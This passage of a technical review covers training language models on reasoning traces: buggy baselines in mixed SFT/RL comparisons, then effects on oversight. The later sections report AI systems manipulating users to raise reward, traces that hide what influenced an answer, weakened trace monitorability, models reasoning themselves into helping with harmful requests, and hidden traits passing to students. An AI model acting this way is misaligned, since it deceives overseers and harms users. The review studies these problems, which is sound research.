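$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = (1-\mu)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)$$

where $\mu$ sets how much the student imitates. The SFT term still gives the student something to learn when all of its own rollouts fail.

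The methods differ mainly in how they set $\mu$. As Yu and colleagues describe, CHORD follows a fixed schedule that moves gradually from SFT to RL, while SRFT adjusts the weights according to the student's entropy. HPT, which Ding and colleagues call UPT, uses SFT on a problem when every rollout fails and GRPO otherwise. LUFFY and ReLIFT are related methods that don't add the losses together. LUFFY places expert traces among the student's rollouts, and ReLIFT alternates between periods of RL and periods of SFT on problems the student couldn't solve.

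The papers that introduced these methods reported better results than SFT followed by RL. Limozin and colleagues found that many of those comparisons used SFT runs with software errors.

The more serious error was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. To save memory, training software splits a batch of examples into small pieces, adds up their gradients and updates the model once. A bug introduced in September 2024 passed on only the first piece's gradient when the optimizer ran on the CPU. Training didn't crash and the loss still went down, but with a batch split into eight pieces, the model would have learned from only an eighth of its data.

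The other error was in how OpenRLHF and some other packages averaged the loss. They averaged it within each piece and then averaged those averages, which gave too much weight to short responses. If one piece has 1,000 tokens and another has 9,000, each token in the first counts nine times as much as each token in the second.

Limozin and colleagues fixed the errors one at a time in SFT runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

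| SFT software | Average over six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| With both errors | 48.3 |
| Averaging fixed | 49.1 |
| Optimizer fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| Separate software without either error | 53.8 |

The mixed methods did not train with DeepSpeed, so its optimizer fault weakened only the baselines. SRFT's baseline had a different problem: its learning rate was a tenth of what the others used, which lowered its score by about 5.5 points in a reproduction. The next table shows the corrected mathematics averages, over six benchmarks for Qwen and five for Llama.

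| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.2 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then RL | 57.0 | 43.7 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 16.2 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 21.5 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 17.0 |
| ReLIFT, run again | 48.8 | 15.6 |
| LUFFY, run again | 46.3 | 14.4 |

Corrected SFT followed by RL came first on both models. Even a version with 50 steps of RL instead of 500 averaged 55.6 on Qwen and used about half as much computation as LUFFY. On tests outside mathematics, SRFT still scored higher, at 62.5 against 59.9.

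The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Limozin and colleagues reran only LUFFY and ReLIFT, once each, and took the other scores from the original papers. In their run, LUFFY scored 3.8 points below its published result on Qwen. Three of the Llama results also used a different prompt format. But LUFFY's published score of 50.1 on Qwen is still well below 57.0, and the 22-point gap on Llama is much too large for prompt format to be a likely explanation.

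Ding and colleagues independently reached the same ranking. With Qwen2.5-7B, they estimated ceilings of 72.7 for LUFFY and 74.3 for a variant of GRPO, while SFT alone reached 76.9 and SFT followed by RL reached 78.1. They trained the mixed methods on far fewer traces, about 37,000, because these methods converged to worse results on the full set. They also tried mixed methods after proper SFT, which Limozin and colleagues point out might still help. Ordinary RL remained the best second stage, and SRFT failed to converge stably. Mixed methods did learn faster early in training with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the specialised model that many of the original papers used to test them.

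The errors may have affected other research too, because the software is so common. Yeo and colleagues, for example, used OpenRLHF, so the averaging error may have lowered their SFT scores. The error would have applied to both long and short traces, so it is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

### When fine-tuning first makes RL worse

SFT before RL doesn't always help. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on a dataset that had worked well for Mistral-NeMo-12B. SFT raised the score far above the base model's, but adding more examples left the score after RL unchanged, and repeating examples lowered it. RL on the original base model gave a better result than RL after SFT.

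Kang and colleagues cite a 2025 study of vision-language models by Hardy Chen and colleagues for the similar view that SFT generalises poorly and that RL does better without it. They also cite Meta's warning, in its account of Llama 4, that too much SFT can constrain later RL.

The strength of the base model explains much of the disagreement. Llama3.2-3B had almost no successes for RL to build on, while DeepSeek-V3-Base could already produce some. Guo and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3-Base's pre-training data included a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models, so it could write plausible solutions for RL to select from. A model that can already do this gains less from imitating someone else's traces and can still lose some of its variety.

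Ding and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that studies reporting harm started from models that had already had instruction training. In their own experiments, SFT on mathematics traces raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on GPQA Diamond by 30 points. Kang and colleagues' results don't fit this explanation, because their two instruction-trained models benefited from SFT and their base model didn't.

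The traces may also be a poor fit for the student. Guo and colleagues skipped SFT for R1-Zero partly because human-written solutions often leave out reflection and checking, so a student that imitates them may explore less. The task could matter too. If a model fails a visual question because it misread the image, learning to reason at greater length may not help. None of these studies varied the base model, the traces and the task separately, so it's unclear how much each contributes. Rather than rely on these explanations, a developer with a strong base model can run RL without SFT as a comparison.

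## What training on traces does to human oversight

Traces let people inspect the reasoning behind an answer, which is the basis of a safety argument for rewarding steps instead of results.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an assistant that learns from users' overall satisfaction and might raise its score by nudging them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people rate each action separately, a later change in users' preferences adds nothing to the reward for the action that caused it, so training doesn't favour the manipulation. Training on results can also favour strategies that nobody understands, while feedback on steps favours reasoning that people can follow and endorse.

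Having people approve each step protects oversight only if the raters understand the task. A program can measure the power use and area of a computer chip, but judging each step of its design takes an expert. Many dense rewards lack this protection. Math-Shepherd and PRIME, for example, derive their step scores from checks of the final answer, so a step can score well without any person approving of it.

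### Right answers with faulty steps

Uesato and colleagues, then at DeepMind, tested part of this argument on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter model. One version learned by SFT on human-written solutions, which they count as process feedback because the model learns to reproduce every step. Another learned by a simple form of RL, repeated rejection sampling on final answers, with 96 solutions per problem. Human annotators then took 200 solutions with correct final answers from each model and checked the steps for mistakes.

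| Training | Method of choosing among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| SFT on human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| SFT, then RL on final answers | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| RL on final answers | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| SFT on human solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
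| SFT on human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

In the first two rows, the models got about the same share of answers wrong, but faulty reasoning behind right answers was 1.7 times as common after RL. One such solution doubled a number because "there are 2 days in a day". The rates depend heavily on how strictly one counts mistakes. The RL rate of 19.8% would fall to 7.9% if both annotators had to find a mistake and rise to 31.7% if one was enough. The equivalent SFT rates are 4.8% and 18.0%, so SFT did better by either standard.

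Human step labels were not essential. The reward model trained only on final answers agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, and with the answer labels it had learned from 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. When they replaced the answer check with this model as the reward in RL, the rate of faulty reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

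They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other tasks, a manipulative step might help produce a highly rated result, and training on results would then do more harm to the reasoning process.

A later study of GRPO supports the main finding but doesn't repeat the experiment. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained models on as few as eight problems. Llama3.2-3B-Instruct neared its maximum training reward after 55 updates, compared with 302 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. But the Llama model gained only 10.8 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.7 for the Qwen model, and many of its correct answers came after steps that didn't justify them. SFT on full traces before GRPO made the steps support the answers better and helped the model generalise, while SFT on final solutions to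 the same problems did not.

SFT improves reasoning only if the traces are sound, and checking only the student model's answers may not show whether they were. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), a student trained on incorrect traces answered 79.3% of questions correctly, compared with 82.0% for one trained on correct traces.

### Whether the trace describes the computation

Even a trace with no mistakes may be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. SFT doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because its loss depends only on how well the student predicts the teacher's words, whatever computation the student uses.

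One common test of faithfulness adds a hint to a multiple-choice question and checks whether the trace acknowledges the hint's influence when it changes the model's answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites earlier acknowledgment rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, and reports rates from 39.7% to 89.9% in its own tests of 12 open-weight reasoning models. Some of that variation may depend on how the traces were classified, since three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. All 12 models had also gone through RL, so these results can't isolate the effect of imitation.

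Models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 provide more direct evidence. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan et al., 2025) compared the answers that models favoured before and after reasoning on common-sense, law-school admissions and science questions. Distilled models changed their answer 65% of the time, compared with 25% for ordinary instruction-trained models and 24% for reasoning models trained with RL. The distilled models therefore relied heavily on their traces.

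Even when those traces affected the answer, they could omit an important influence on it. In some tests, the prompt said that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When this changed the answers of the two smaller distilled models, their traces often raised the probability of the professor's answer step by step without mentioning the professor.

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal activations to estimate, at each step, whether it already favoured the correct answer, and checked whether the trace had stated that answer yet. The table shows how often the estimate and the trace agreed, averaged over seven benchmarks.

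| Size | Qwen2.5 model | Qwen2.5 model distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 72.4% | 71.9% |
| 14B | 50.1% | 55.7% |
| 32B | 66.3% | 55.7% |

Distillation had no consistent effect. The task mattered far more, with agreement for the distilled 32B model ranging from 23.1% on MMLU-Pro to 89.0% on an object-tracking test. Across nine models, 58% of the mismatches came from steps that hardly changed the internal estimate. Replacing the text of such steps had almost no effect on accuracy, so the answers apparently didn't depend on much of that text. But a mismatch doesn't prove that a trace is misleading, since a model that leans towards an answer and then checks it would also produce one.

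Training on a teacher's reasoning can also make a model's answers depend less on the evidence. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base to answer questions about scientific papers, then edited a key fact in each test paper so that a different answer became correct.

| Training | Correct, original paper | Correct, edited paper | Kept the old answer | Claims the paper supported |
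|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% | 69.8% |
| SFT on answers only | 50.2% | 43.8% | 23.7% | 67.5% |
| SFT on traces with correct answers | 51.4% | 42.3% | 29.6% | 64.2% |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% | 57.0% |
| On-policy distillation, teacher shown the key passage | 60.6% | 52.6% | 14.8% | 76.0% |

The "kept the old answer" column covers only questions the model got right with the original paper. Standard distillation made the student more accurate on ordinary papers but less responsive to their content. Kept answers rose by about 20 points on questions where the untrained student had most strongly favoured the original answer without seeing the paper, and by about 5 points where that preference was weakest.

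Showing the teacher the passage that determines the answer reversed the problem. Kaur and colleagues, by contrast, found that a teacher with the solution harms the student. The results may differ because this student also had the passage in its paper and could learn to use it.

Step rewards bring a further risk, because rewarding how reasoning looks can make it less informative to a monitor. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe current practice as protecting traces from direct optimisation pressure. Outcome-reward RL doesn't reliably make traces more informative. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found that any improvement depended strongly on the training data and didn't follow from better reasoning performance.

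### How ordinary traces weaken refusals

The excuses that Ren and colleagues saw after fine-tuning on mathematics are common in open reasoning models. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, tested such models on 313 harmful requests. The original models complied less than 5% of the time, while the versions trained to reason about mathematics, science or code complied 60% to 95% of the time. These rates use a strict threshold of 2 on a scale from 1 (completely safe) to 5. In 20% to 60% of the harmful responses, the model reasoned its way into helping in its trace, for example by supposing that someone asking how to steal credit card details was testing a shop's security.

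The models could still recognise harm. When asked directly, they classified 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe. They also hadn't copied the excuses from their training data, since common phrases such as "maybe the user" didn't appear in the training data for s1.1, a model trained on only 1,000 traces.

In this case the written reasoning does seem to affect the outcome. Yong and Bach had the model rewrite 102 sentences that made excuses until the excuses were gone. The original sentences raised an internal measure of willingness to comply by 3.1, while the rewritten ones left it almost unchanged.

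Comparisons of finished models show smaller differences. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of OLMo 3 7B trained from the same base model. After SFT, the reasoning version gave unsafe answers to 8.9% of harmful requests on one benchmark, and the ordinary version to 3.0%. After all training, the rates were 7.6% and 3.9%. The two versions were trained on different data, so the gap may not come from reasoning. Both were far safer than the base model, which gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests. A model trained on long traces can evidently still refuse most harmful requests.

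Latif and colleagues also tested the same Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. Switching it on raised the unsafe rate from 31.7% to 40.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 18.3% to 20.0% for the 8-billion-parameter one. Writing out reasoning can therefore make a model somewhat less safe even if its parameters don't change.

Training data without long traces can also weaken refusals. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions, weakened them in all 21 LoRA runs on seven chat models. Datasets for specific tasks mostly had little effect, although GSM8K raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points in one model. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that LoRA training on GSM8K also weakened refusals substantially in two other models. Short mathematics solutions can therefore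 weaken refusals, but Ren and colleagues' comparison of short solutions and full traces on the same problems suggests that full traces weaken them more.

### Traces that reason about safety rules

Developers can also use traces to teach a model when to refuse. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company did this for its o-series models. OpenAI put the relevant safety rules in the prompt of a reasoning model trained without safety data, and the model wrote traces that applied the rules to users' requests. A reward model that was also given the rules filtered the results. OpenAI then removed the rules from the prompts and fine-tuned a model on the remaining examples, so that model had to learn both the rules and how to apply them. RL followed, with the same reward model supplying the reward.

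OpenAI reported that o1 was better than GPT-4o and two competitors' models at resisting attempts to get around its rules, and that it also refused fewer harmless requests. Both tests matter because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first. But o1 differed from those models in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the safety traces.

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) explains that later projects often use a separate, stronger model to write the traces. For *STAR-1* (2025), Wang, Tu and colleagues collected about 530,000 harmful instructions and removed duplicates, which left 40,961. GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories, and DeepSeek-R1 answered each instruction with the policy for its category in the prompt. GPT-4o then scored the responses on safety, use of the relevant rules and quality of reasoning.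 2,368 responses got full marks on all three, and the researchers reduced these to 1,000 to balance the categories and sources.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned five R1-distilled models on the resulting data. The table gives three of these models' average scores on four safety benchmarks and five reasoning benchmarks.

| Distilled model | Safety before | Safety after | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
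|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35.8 | 90.3 | 44.2 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.4 | 93.3 | 60.4 | 57.4 |
| Llama3.1 8B | 55.7 | 94.6 | 56.3 | 55.2 |

Across all five, safety rose by an average of 40 points and reasoning fell by 1.1. Safety traces may not need to be elaborate. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes work in which simple reasoning gave comparable safety in models that read images.

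Even fewer safety examples can be enough if they are included from the start. Yong and Bach added 50 STAR-1 examples to the 1,000 problems used for s1.1 and repeated the fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The new model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and did as well as the earlier one on GPQA Diamond and MATH-500. However, the traces for about 37% of its safe responses still contained an excuse for helping.

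Latif and colleagues restored safety by training with a reward instead of a set of traces. Their method makes small random changes to the model's parameters and moves the model towards the changes that score best. For harmful requests, three quarters of the reward depends on the answer and one quarter on the trace. With 30 training prompts, the method made a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model safer and largely preserved its mathematics score. But the same Claude model graded both training and testing, so the trained model may have learned that grader's particular preferences.

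### Traits that pass from teacher to student

Training on a teacher's output can pass on traits never mentioned in the text, an effect researchers call subliminal learning. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which a teacher model, prompted to prefer owls, wrote number sequences. A student trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. The preference transferred when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

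*Beyond Owls* concludes that learned capabilities can also transfer through unrelated text. It trained a teacher on an arbitrary task, raising the teacher's accuracy from 27.3% to 95.2%, then trained a student on 11,000 of the teacher's answers to general instructions. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that subliminal learning also occurs with code and reasoning traces. It explains that the student learns a steering vector, a shift in its internal activations that reproduces the teacher's bias.

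The effect may depend on the training method as well as the base model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA and notes that students inherit the trait only sometimes. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the LoRA explanation is hard to check for those models.

If a shared base model is necessary, a dataset of DeepSeek-R1's traces poses little risk of this kind to a Qwen student. Self-distillation is riskier because teacher and student start from the same parameters. Reading the traces and removing suspicious ones would not reliably prevent this, since the numbers in the owl experiment contained nothing about owls.
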